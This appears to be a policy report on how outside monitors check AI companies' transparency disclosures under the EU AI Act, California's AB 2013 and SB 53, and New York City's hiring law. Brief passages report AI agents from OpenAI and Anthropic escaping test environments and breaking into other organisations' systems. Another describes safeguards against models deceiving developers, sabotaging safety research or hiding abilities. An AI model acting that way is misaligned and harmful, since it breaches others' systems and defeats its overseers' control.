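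Percy Liang, another author, consulted for Microsoft until 2023 and co-founded Together AI, which sells computing services for open models. Together AI isn't in the index, but some of its business depends on models from companies that are. Rishi Bommasani helped write the EU's Code of Practice, but he and his colleagues didn't credit the code for its signatories' higher scores.

The Stanford centre's partnership with IBM deserves the most attention because IBM came first, with 95 points. The evidence for those points is public, so a team with no connection to Stanford or IBM could rescore IBM's report in a few days, which would be more convincing than any declaration.

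The index has also had help from a critic. Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023), in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, argued that the first edition defined transparency in a way that suited technology companies. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models and so had a stake in the argument, also published the critique. Nathan Lambert later reviewed the indicators for the 2025 edition. As a safeguard, the Dublin lab could cheaply invite a critic to examine its questions before scoring begins.

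### From a low grade to a breach of law

Anyone may give an opinion on whether a summary breaks the law, but only the Commission can formally find that a provider has breached Article 53(1)(d) and impose a fine. The Court of Justice can overturn the fine.

The AI Accountability Lab's wording is not always consistent. On its methodology page, the lab says in one paragraph that low-quality summaries are "likely to not meet" the legal duty and in another that they are "potentially in breach" of it. "Likely" is a much stronger claim, and the lab has no record of past rulings to base it on. In its register, the lab is more careful about missing summaries, writing only that it "could not discover" the documents.

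Before a monitor suggests that a summary breaches the law, it should be able to answer yes to four questions:

- Does the duty cover this model?
- Has the deadline passed?
- Is the missing information required, and not just recommended or optional?
- Has the provider failed to give a lawful reason for leaving it out?

The last question matters most for older models, because the European Commission accepts some gaps in their summaries if the provider explains them, including gaps where the missing information would take disproportionate effort to retrieve.

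A monitor can make a strong case without overstating it. For GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI filled in the field for the most relevant domains with kinds of site, such as patent repositories and community sites, and named no domain. A monitor can state this, quote the template's requirement and add that, in its opinion, the answer doesn't meet it. The table applies the same approach to other findings.

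| Finding | Too strong | Better supported |
|---|---|---|
| No summary found for GPT-5.6 Sol | "OpenAI broke the law" | "We found no summary naming Sol as of 2 December. We believe one is due, for these reasons." |
| No domains named for GPT-5.5 | "OpenAI is hiding its sources" | "OpenAI named no domains. In our opinion, this falls short of the template." |
| An F for Phi-4 | "Microsoft's summary is illegal" | "The document lacks several required sections. Microsoft's deadline is August 2027." |
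| A C for transparency | "The summary is non-compliant" | "The summary lost points on these required fields and on these recommended details." |

### Lawsuits and lost access

Careful wording also protects the monitor, since technology companies have targeted outside researchers before. In July 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published reports on hate speech on the platform. X accused it of collecting posts in breach of the site's terms and blamed it for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. In March 2024, after eight months of litigation, a federal judge in California, Charles Breyer, dismissed the case, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed.

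A company can also cut off a researcher's access without going to court. Researchers at New York University had asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements they saw on Facebook. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which also ended their access to data they were using to study misinformation. Facebook cited its privacy obligations under an order from the US Federal Trade Commission. A senior official at the agency then wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order didn't prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

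Graders of public summaries are less exposed to this kind of retaliation because they need no account or special data, and a provider can't withdraw a summary without breaching its own duty. Researchers who test whether a summary is true are more vulnerable, because many of their methods require thousands of queries to the provider's model, and the provider can close their accounts. One indicator in the Stanford index covers whether a company discloses its policy on legal action against outside evaluators who act in good faith. A promise not to sue these evaluators or suspend their accounts would protect them more than the disclosure does.

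The Dublin lab could still face a defamation claim over a grade or a "missing" label, possibly from a company in the same city, since the provider named in OpenAI's summaries is a Dublin company. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to let courts quickly dismiss manifestly unfounded claims against people who speak out on public matters, but it applies only to cases with a cross-border element, which a dispute between two Dublin organisations might lack. The lab's best protection is a saved copy of the document, a dated record of its search and the provider's reply.

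## How findings reach the EU AI Office

A monitor can describe the faults in a summary but can't make the provider fix them. Article 88 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that only the European Commission can enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and that the Commission entrusts this work to the AI Office. Ireland's regulators therefore can't use the Act to fine OpenAI's Dublin company for a poor summary. A monitor that wants enforcement as well as publicity has to get its findings to the AI Office.

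### Documents, evaluations, corrections and fines

The AI Office has three escalating powers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission can also impose fines.

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can start by requesting the documents that providers must draw up under Article 53, and anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may answer for a provider, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

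The AI Office's power to demand records is its most useful one for checking public summaries. The Dublin researchers can see that OpenAI named no scraped domains for GPT-5.5, but the AI Office could obtain the crawler's records and count the domains itself.

If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists access through a programming interface and to source code among the things the Commission can request. The Commission can also appoint independent experts. But an evaluation is a poor way to check a summary, since tests on a model rarely reveal what the provider trained it on. Article 92 covers access to the model and doesn't mention training data, so the Office would probably have to request data records under Article 91.

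The Commission can then ask the provider to comply, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may do this only "where necessary and appropriate", according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, so a recall over a blank field is very unlikely. Before using any of these powers, the Office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider.

A provider risks a fine if it breaches the Act, ignores a request for information or a requested measure, gives misleading answers, or refuses access to its model. The European Commission's *Article 101* page sets out the limits:

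- The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently.
- The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
- The amount must be proportionate and reflect the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.
- The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply.
- The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The two maximums, €15 million and 3% of turnover, are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined €15 million, three quarters of its turnover, while the maximum for a company with a turnover of €100 billion is €3 billion. Proportionality should keep the fine for an incomplete form far below either amount.

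Fines will also take time. The Commission published draft procedural rules in March 2026, and the law firm CMS noted their "tightly structured defence rights". PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the 2026 amendment added inspections and penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. But the article links these to AI systems such as chatbots, so they probably don't apply to a model's training summary.

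### Ways in for outside findings

The Commission didn't design any of its reporting channels for monitors, and the one open to everybody excludes public summaries.

| Route | Who may use it | Does it cover public summaries? | What the sender can expect | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public complaint tool | Any person or organisation | No | A reference number, and a notice if the complaint is outside the Office's remit | Article 85 |
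| Downstream providers' channel | Companies that build AI systems on a general-purpose model | Yes | The same, and a promise to examine the complaint | Article 89(2) |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Yes | Progress updates in a secure inbox | Article 87, which applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive |
| Scientific panel | The panel's 60 independent experts | Perhaps, through a request for information | The Office must assess the request | Articles 90 and 91(3) |
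| National authorities | Market surveillance authorities | Perhaps | No set response | Article 88(2) |
| Informal contact | Anyone | Yes | A reply, if the sender is an EU citizen writing to the Commission | The EU treaties' right to an answer |

None of these routes obliges the Office to open an investigation.

The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page tells people not to use the public tool for breaches of Articles 53 to 55. That includes universities and charities, although Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists public interest organisations among the tool's possible users. The tool covers AI systems made by the same company as the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms. Someone could therefore use it to complain about ChatGPT, but not about the training summary for the model behind it.

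The exclusion seems to follow from how the Act divides enforcement. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach, and the authority must take the complaint into account. Those authorities don't supervise general-purpose models, so the right to complain doesn't cover those models. The result is still odd, because the summary is meant to help authors and the public, and neither has a formal way to report that it is missing.

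According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), companies that build products on someone else's model can report breaches of Articles 53 to 55, including a missing summary. To do so, a company emails a signed form that explains why it qualifies and gives reasons for the complaint, preferably with evidence. A page from the Dublin register, with the saved copy of the summary, could serve as evidence.

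Few companies are likely to use this channel against a supplier they depend on. They can't complain anonymously, and PPC Land points out that the supplier can read the file when it defends itself and that the Commission keeps personal data from the case for ten years after closing it. Universities might be more willing to complain. A university that runs a student helpdesk on a commercial model may qualify as a downstream provider, because the Act's definition of a provider includes public bodies that put an AI system into service under their own name, even free of charge.

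Insiders can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool that the Commission launched in November 2025 for employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The Office can use the tool's secure inbox to ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). This is probably the best way to find out whether a summary is true, because an engineer may know that the company trained on pirated books, which a monitor can hardly ever prove. The Dublin lab can't file such a report itself, but it could link to the tool from every evaluation page.

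The scientific panel's formal alerts are for systemic risks, so an incomplete summary wouldn't justify one. But the panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider if the panel needs it for its tasks. The AI Office must assess whether to request the information, according to SpringLex's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance*, which reproduces the panel's rules. A monitor could send its findings to panel members, who may ignore them.

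National authorities can also ask the Commission to use its powers when their own work requires it. Many of these authorities were barely set up in 2026. By March, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The remaining route is informal contact, which can still work because the AI Office doesn't need a complaint to act. *Article 89* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) allows it to take "the necessary actions" to monitor whether providers comply, and reading a public register is one of the easiest. Civil society groups also meet its staff in the Advisory Forum, a body that advises the Commission. At the forum's meeting on 16 November 2026, the Office gave an update on enforcement, and members elected Laura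 Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as one of two co-chairs, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### What rightsholders can do in national courts

An author who believes a provider copied her book illegally can sue for copyright infringement in a national court without waiting for the AI Office, and can ask for damages and an order to stop. The AI Act gives her no explicit right to sue over a missing summary, and it is unsettled whether a court would accept such a claim under another law, such as unfair competition law.

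Her copyright claim depends partly on whether she opted out. EU law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has reserved her rights appropriately, for example through machine-readable instructions on a website. If she has, the provider needs her permission. The Court of Justice is due to interpret this exception in case C-250/25, which was still pending in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026).

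If a summary names the crawler and the months of collection, she can begin to build a case by matching those details with her server logs and her record of the opt-out.

Courts can also order a provider to hand over evidence. Under Article 6 of the EU's Intellectual Property Rights Enforcement Directive, a claimant must first present reasonably available evidence that supports her claim and specify the evidence she wants from the other side. Article 8, which the European Commission mentions in its reply to Parliament, lets courts order an infringer to disclose where infringing goods or services came from. Under either article, a court is unlikely to order a search of the training data on suspicion alone. A named dataset that contains an author's book could give her the initial evidence she needs. She may face another obstacle if the provider did its copying in the United States, since it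 is disputed whether European copyright law then applies.

The European Parliament considers these rules inadequate for generative AI. In its reply, the Commission promised to look into measures to strengthen rightsholders' position and to explore whether they need other ways to get information. For now, rightsholders can expect the AI Office to deal with a blank field in a summary, but not with claims for compensation.

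### The first requests for information

Press accounts give different dates for the start of enforcement. The best-placed source is Mätzler, whose firm represents providers and who dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. This fits Euractiv's report on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP story, gives 1 September, which is when the Commission spoke about the requests it had already sent.

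A spokesman said on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received information requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release.

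Virkkunen said that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the public summary form or had not answered its earlier informal questions about copyright. A company that doesn't reply can expect a second request and then a fine. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them more complicated than the title suggested.

On its register, the AI Accountability Lab describes the AI Office as "currently investigating compliance regarding public summaries", citing Euractiv. That is a little too strong if readers take it to mean a formal investigation, since The Star calls the requests a preliminary step that may or may not lead to one. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, so outsiders can't check whether they include IBM, Almawave, WRITER and ServiceNow, the four companies on the lab's missing list with no summary in the register.

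By early December there was no public sign of a fine, a corrective measure or a formal investigation over a public summary. Three months is a short time for a case of this kind, and the Commission may have settled some cases privately. The number of known summaries roughly doubled between early August and early December, and providers may have published some of the new ones in response to the requests.

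The Commission is also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about unrelated incidents in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from both companies got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The table lists the inquiries separately.

| Requests sent | Recipients | Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | More than 30 unnamed companies | Copyright compliance, including missing summaries | No announced outcome |
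| August | Some developers of the most advanced models | Security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release | No announced outcome |
| October | OpenAI and Anthropic | The break-ins by AI agents | The Commission is assessing the replies |

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of the break-ins could open in December or January. If they do, headlines about "AI Act probes" into OpenAI and Anthropic will not be about the companies' training summaries.

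### Fire alarms and police patrols

The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin hopes its work will help the AI Office. It suggests on the register that patterns of faults across many summaries could show which problems should be addressed through guidance or "enforced with priority" by the Office.

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress looks for violations on its own initiative by examining a sample of an agency's work. In "fire-alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups detect violations and seek a remedy, and it steps in when they complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms because the people who complain take on much of the burden, patrols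 miss violations outside their sample, and complaints help clarify what a vague law forbids. They conceded that fire-alarm oversight tends to favour individuals and organised groups over the public at large.

The AI Office has the same choice in supervising companies. The theory only partly fits the monitors, because a fire alarm depends on people noticing the fire. An author usually can't tell whether a provider used her book, and even if she suspects it, she can't file a complaint through the public tool. The Dublin lab notices problems for her, but it has no formal way to report them either.

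The lab's findings could still save the Office a lot of work. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM and Black Forest Labs account for 32 of the 46 models on the December missing list, so the Office could deal with most of the list by writing to those five companies. The notes on incomplete summaries would also help, because a request for information must specify what the Commission wants, and the lab has already listed the blank fields.

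Dated records could matter even more if the Commission proposes a fine, because it has to show intent or negligence. A provider that left a fault in place for months after the lab published it would find it harder to claim it was an innocent mistake. Saved copies also help establish how long a breach lasted, which affects the size of the fine. They helped establish how late OpenAI's GPT-5.5 summary was, although that delay came before the Commission's powers began and may not count towards a fine.

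The missing list gives the Office less information, since the Office would have to establish for itself when each model reached the EU market and whether it is large enough to count. It is also unclear whether the Office has used the list. The lab posted its August list 17 days before the first requests went out, but the Commission had been in informal contact with providers and could have drawn up its own.

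### Replacing or steering the regulator

Some people worry that outside monitors will end up doing the regulator's job. If Mozilla pays a university to find the missing summaries, governments have less reason to pay AI Office staff to look for them, and the work stops when the grant ends. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face from "a company blog post". He urged the Office to be more active. That incident concerned security, but it shows how a regulator can come to rely on what others choose to publish.

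The evidence is mixed on how far the Office relies on outsiders to check summaries. Outsiders did most of the visible checking during the year in which the Office couldn't enforce the duty. Once it had its powers, the Office wrote to more than 30 companies within about three weeks, so it wasn't leaving everything to volunteers. Outside monitors can't replace a regulator that won't act, because they have no power to demand anything. The Oxford trial trackers gave the FDA a free list of overdue trials for years, and the FDA did little with it. The Office could settle much of the doubt by publishing its own list of the models that need a summary.

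The worry that monitors' findings will steer the Office seems more serious. Monitors find faults that are visible from outside, mostly missing documents, blank fields and vague wording. A provider that fills in every field but leaves out a pirated library gets a good grade. If the Office worked through the register from the lowest grades up, it would start with companies such as Midjourney and DeepSeek, whose faults are already public, and reach that provider last.

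In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that providers still largely decide which of their safety judgments are worth disclosing, so the Office may never see the ones that matter. Lena proposes that the Office keep a public list of the points at which such judgments arise and make providers account for each. One such point is when a provider decides whether to keep a training data source after a copyright complaint, a decision few summaries explain.

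The Office could reasonably start with missing summaries, which are simple to prove. According to Lawfare, the Office's choices in its first months will likely shape how seriously providers take the rules. A quick decision against a large company that had published no summary for a model would probably prompt more summaries than a long investigation of a single dataset.

But the Office also needs some police patrols, meaning random checks on the records behind summaries, which only it can run. If it checked five of the register's 80 summaries each year, each would have about a 6% chance of being checked that year. Although that is low, a provider with a complete but false summary currently has little reason to expect that anyone will check it.

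## Outside monitoring under US state and city laws

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's public summary, so monitors there work with state and city laws, which differ in who can act on their findings. California's training-data law, AB 2013, doesn't specify who enforces it. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce California's safety law, SB 53. In New York City, a city agency enforces the law on automated hiring tools, which has been in force since 2023. That law has the most instructive record of the three because outsiders have checked employers' compliance and state auditors have reviewed the agency's enforcement.

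### What companies posted under AB 2013

AB 2013 lists 12 topics that a developer's summary must cover but doesn't specify how detailed a "high-level summary" has to be. Shen and colleagues read what three of the largest developers posted when the law took effect.

OpenAI published a short document listing broad categories of data: publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google published a similarly brief statement covering all its generative AI services, from Search and YouTube to Pixel phones and Gemini. It doesn't show whether any of those products share training data. Google was more open about copyright, acknowledging that its datasets may include protected material and that some contain personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every topic, including how it acquired and processed data.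 Shen and colleagues concluded that none of the three documents was specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

The law firm Goodwin (2026) assessed OpenAI more favorably, noting that its summary touches on all 12 categories. Both assessments can be right, since a summary can touch on a topic in half a sentence. A simple checklist would therefore be of little use to a monitor, because OpenAI's vague document would satisfy every item. Goodwin also observed that many AI developers had apparently been waiting to see what the largest ones posted, and expected these developers to follow those examples. If so, the largest developers are setting the standard that the legislature left open.

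The summaries give individuals a few leads. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's model Grok was trained on her drawing. She may find a source and a collection period to check, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. OpenAI's collection period, which begins around 2018, is too long to rule out much.

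Reading a disclosure closely can still reveal useful details. Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* reports that an AI-text detector rated Anthropic's document as almost certainly machine-written, and that the PDF's title still contained the word "DRAFT". The detector's result doesn't show whether the document is accurate. The title is more useful because anyone can check it and ask Anthropic whether this is the final version.

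### Who can enforce AB 2013

AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own. Enforcement would probably go through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the Attorney General sue businesses for unlawful practices. Shen and colleagues put the maximum civil penalty at $2,500 per violation, so a $15 million penalty would require 6,000 violations. No court has yet decided how to count violations of AB 2013.

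Much of the vagueness came from bargaining in the legislature. After opponents objected that the bill threatened trade secrets and used unclear terms, legislators changed "a description" of the datasets to "a high-level summary" and later allowed developers to give sizes in general ranges. They also did not require a standard format. Shen and colleagues point to California's earlier privacy disclosures, which also had no standard format and which critics called "functionally useless".

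California appears to expect some enforcement. According to Popular AI, the state's Justice Department, which the Attorney General heads, asked for money to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty. But Sokhansanj (2026) noted in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that in January 2026 the Attorney General had neither issued guidance nor begun enforcement. A monitor could report a missing summary to the department, but it had no official standard to cite if a summary was inadequate.

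Private lawsuits are unlikely to fill the gap. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a novelist would have to show that she lost money because a developer failed to disclose something. Showing that the developer trained on her novel wouldn't be enough, since that is a different wrong. Even if she won, she could get only an injunction or restitution, not civil penalties. Shen and colleagues therefore expect people like her to sue under copyright or privacy law instead.

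The risk of such lawsuits also discourages developers from disclosing much. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit by authors over pirated books, which is 600,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

### xAI's challenge

xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It argued that the law forces it to give away trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and is too vague. The next day it posted a limited summary of its own, which it said revealed no trade secrets, according to PPC Land (2026).

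That summary helped xAI establish its right to sue. The state wouldn't rule out enforcing the law against xAI, and Judge Jesus Bernal found that a company that had disclosed only part of what the law might require faced a credible threat of enforcement. But on 4 March 2026 he refused to block enforcement while the case continued.

Bernal found xAI's trade secret argument too abstract because the company hadn't alleged that its datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. On vagueness, he reasoned that a precise list of topics follows the phrase "high-level summary", and that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty.

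The free-speech claim came closest to succeeding. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between products. He therefore applied an intermediate test, which requires California to show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and isn't more extensive than necessary. He thought xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning on this point, though not the likelihood it needed for an injunction.

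The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) excerpts the order, in which Bernal rejected the idea that no consumer could use information about training data but allowed that further evidence might show "the limited utility of high-level dataset summaries". Monitors' findings could therefore count against the law. If researchers show that nobody can learn anything from the summaries, California could argue that developers should disclose more, but xAI could argue that the duty serves no purpose.

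The state faces a similar difficulty. Sokhansanj argues that xAI's trade-secrets claim would be much weaker if the Attorney General accepted summaries as general as OpenAI's. California's lawyers have since told the appeals court that the law calls only for high-level descriptions. That is a sensible defense of the law, but it would make it awkward for the same office to pursue a company because its summary is too general.

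xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In July the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) brief supported the state, arguing for a relaxed test for laws that promote accurate information about products. The court heard the case on 18 November, when Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the main case until it does. Meanwhile, developers still have to publish their summaries.

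The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a ruling for California wouldn't settle whether the law is constitutional. A ruling for xAI could reach well beyond training data because, as Sokhansanj points out, the company's free-speech arguments would also threaten safety disclosures under SB 53.

### Penalties under SB 53

SB 53 is easier to enforce on paper. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* gives the penalty as up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. It applies to a large developer that:

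- fails to publish or send a required document
- makes a false or misleading statement that the law prohibits
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- doesn't follow its own published safety framework

SB 53 gives monitors unusual scope because they can compare what a company does with what it promised, whereas under AB 2013 they can compare a document only with a list of topics. SB 53's penalty clause doesn't cover developers below the $500 million revenue threshold, even though they must publish transparency reports.

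According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), legislators removed the bill's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Without the audits, the public depends more on journalists, researchers and whistleblowers to notice when a company breaks a promise.

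SB 53 handles secrets better than AB 2013. A developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but where possible it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the full text for five years. A monitor can then see that something is missing, and the Attorney General can ask for it later. Under AB 2013, a developer can write a vaguer sentence instead, and readers won't know what it left out.

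A developer may include the transparency report in a longer document such as a system card, the technical and safety report that usually accompanies a new model, so finding it takes some reading. The law also requires California's Office of Emergency Services to let the public report critical safety incidents. But that channel is for events such as a loss of control that injures someone, so it doesn't suit a monitor who believes a company skipped a safeguard before anything went wrong.

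### The Midas Project's allegation

The first prominent test came within six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety rules. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework requires at that level.

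The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI told Fortune that they weren't required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). In OpenAI's reading, they are needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

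OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have resolved any doubt before the release. It also said OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes.

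The dispute therefore depends partly on what the framework required on the day of release, which anyone can investigate by reading it. If it required the safeguards for every "high" model, OpenAI probably broke its own rule, however reasonable its later explanation. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith, but its penalty clause has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. If the "clarification" changed the rule, OpenAI had to publish the modified framework with a justification within 30 days.

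The other question, whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, matters only if OpenAI's reading is right. Outsiders are in a much weaker position to answer it. They can test the public model themselves, but the Attorney General could demand OpenAI's internal results and the expert advice the company relied on.

A spokesperson for the Attorney General said the department was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but couldn't comment on any investigation or confirm that there was one. This is normal for a prosecutor, but it meant the Midas Project couldn't tell whether the state was examining its allegation or had ignored it.

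Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the apparent breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires only that a company choose its own safety plan, which it may change, and be honest about following it. Unfortunately, this makes precise promises riskier for a company than vague ones, because monitors can almost never show that it failed to "consider appropriate measures." Vague wording already protects companies that publish training-data summaries, and SB 53 also lets companies use it in the safety plans they are judged against.

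The Midas Project had clashed with OpenAI before. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed the group during the company's legal dispute with Elon Musk, demanding its communications with journalists and lawmakers, among other things. OpenAI said such subpoenas were meant to uncover conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. This history is a reason to read the group's accusations carefully, but the framework is public, so readers can check for themselves what the rule says.

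### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions in New York City. *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026) summarises the duties, which began on 5 July 2023. Before using such a tool, an employer must have an independent auditor check it for bias, and repeat the audit every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days in advance. Penalties start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for later violations.

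In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested whether job seekers could find these disclosures. They had 155 students look for the documents from 391 employers as an applicant would, and record how easy they were to find and use. The students found bias audits for 18 employers (4.6%) and notices about automated tools for 13 (3.3%).

The study can't show that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law. Employers have nothing to publish if they don't use an automated tool or use one only lightly. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override human judgement. An applicant can't see whether an employer uses a tool in any of these ways. Employers may also send the notice by post or email, so someone who checks only the website can miss it.

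Suppose three companies have no audit on their websites. One has people read every application. Another uses software to score candidates but treats the score as a minor factor. The third rejects everyone below a certain score and has never commissioned an audit. Only the third is breaking the law, but an outside monitor can't tell that from the websites. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the absence of a posted audit is consistent with both obeying the law and violating it.

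Employers' freedom to decide whether the law covers them may also distort the audits that do appear. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is:

40 / 50 = 0.8

Ratios below 0.8 are a common warning sign of discrimination in US employment cases. Nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but an employer with a bad result also has a strong reason to decide that its tool isn't covered by the law and publish nothing. Averaging the published ratios could therefore make hiring software in the city look much fairer than it is.

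The Dublin researchers have a milder version of this problem with small AI models, because they can at least see that a model exists and estimate its size. In New York, whether the law applies depends on how an employer uses a score, and that use leaves no public trace.

### The audit of the enforcer

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit that called this enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

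The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance. The department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The gap is strong evidence that the department's count was low because of how it looked for violations rather than because employers were complying. Even if only half of the auditors' findings were real breaches, the department would have missed most of them.

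The comparison is much better evidence about the department than about employers. The 17 instances don't show that 53% of the companies broke the law, because one company can account for several instances. The instances are also only potential ones, since auditors who examine an employer's public documents can't easily see how it uses its software. A set of 32 companies is also a poor basis for estimating compliance across the city.

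Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists other faults: inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records, weak reviews of bias audits and few investigations on the department's own initiative. The small number of such investigations is especially damaging because candidates who never receive a notice have no reason to suspect that software rejected them, and so are unlikely to complain.

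The auditors made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to adopt most of them, a more definite response than monitors usually get. The students' study had exposed the law's weakness more than a year earlier, but the department had no duty to answer it. The Comptroller's staff could examine the department's procedures and compare its reviews with their own, which no university could have done without the department's cooperation. Monitors elsewhere might get further with an unresponsive regulator if they also send their evidence to whoever audits it.

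### What makes a finding usable

Enforcers can act most easily on an outside finding that comes close to proving a breach. How close a finding can come depends largely on how legislators worded the duty.

| | AB 2013 | SB 53 | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders tell who must publish? | Usually, since the law covers most generative AI offered to Californians | Often, though computing power and revenue may be private | Rarely, because it depends on how an employer uses a tool |
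| Where do they look? | The developer's website | The developer's website, possibly inside a system card | The employer's website, but notices may go directly to candidates |
| What can they prove from public documents? | That a summary is missing or omits a topic | That a document is missing, or that stated conduct conflicts with the framework | That a published audit is out of date or incomplete |
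| Who can impose or seek a penalty? | Probably the Attorney General, under another law | Only the Attorney General | The city's consumer and worker protection department |

Shen and colleagues propose that disclosure laws should name a primary agency, give it enough resources and set penalties in proportion to the violation. New York City's experience suggests that this isn't enough. The city named an agency, but when an employer published nothing, the agency couldn't tell whether the law applied to that employer. It also reviewed the published documents badly.

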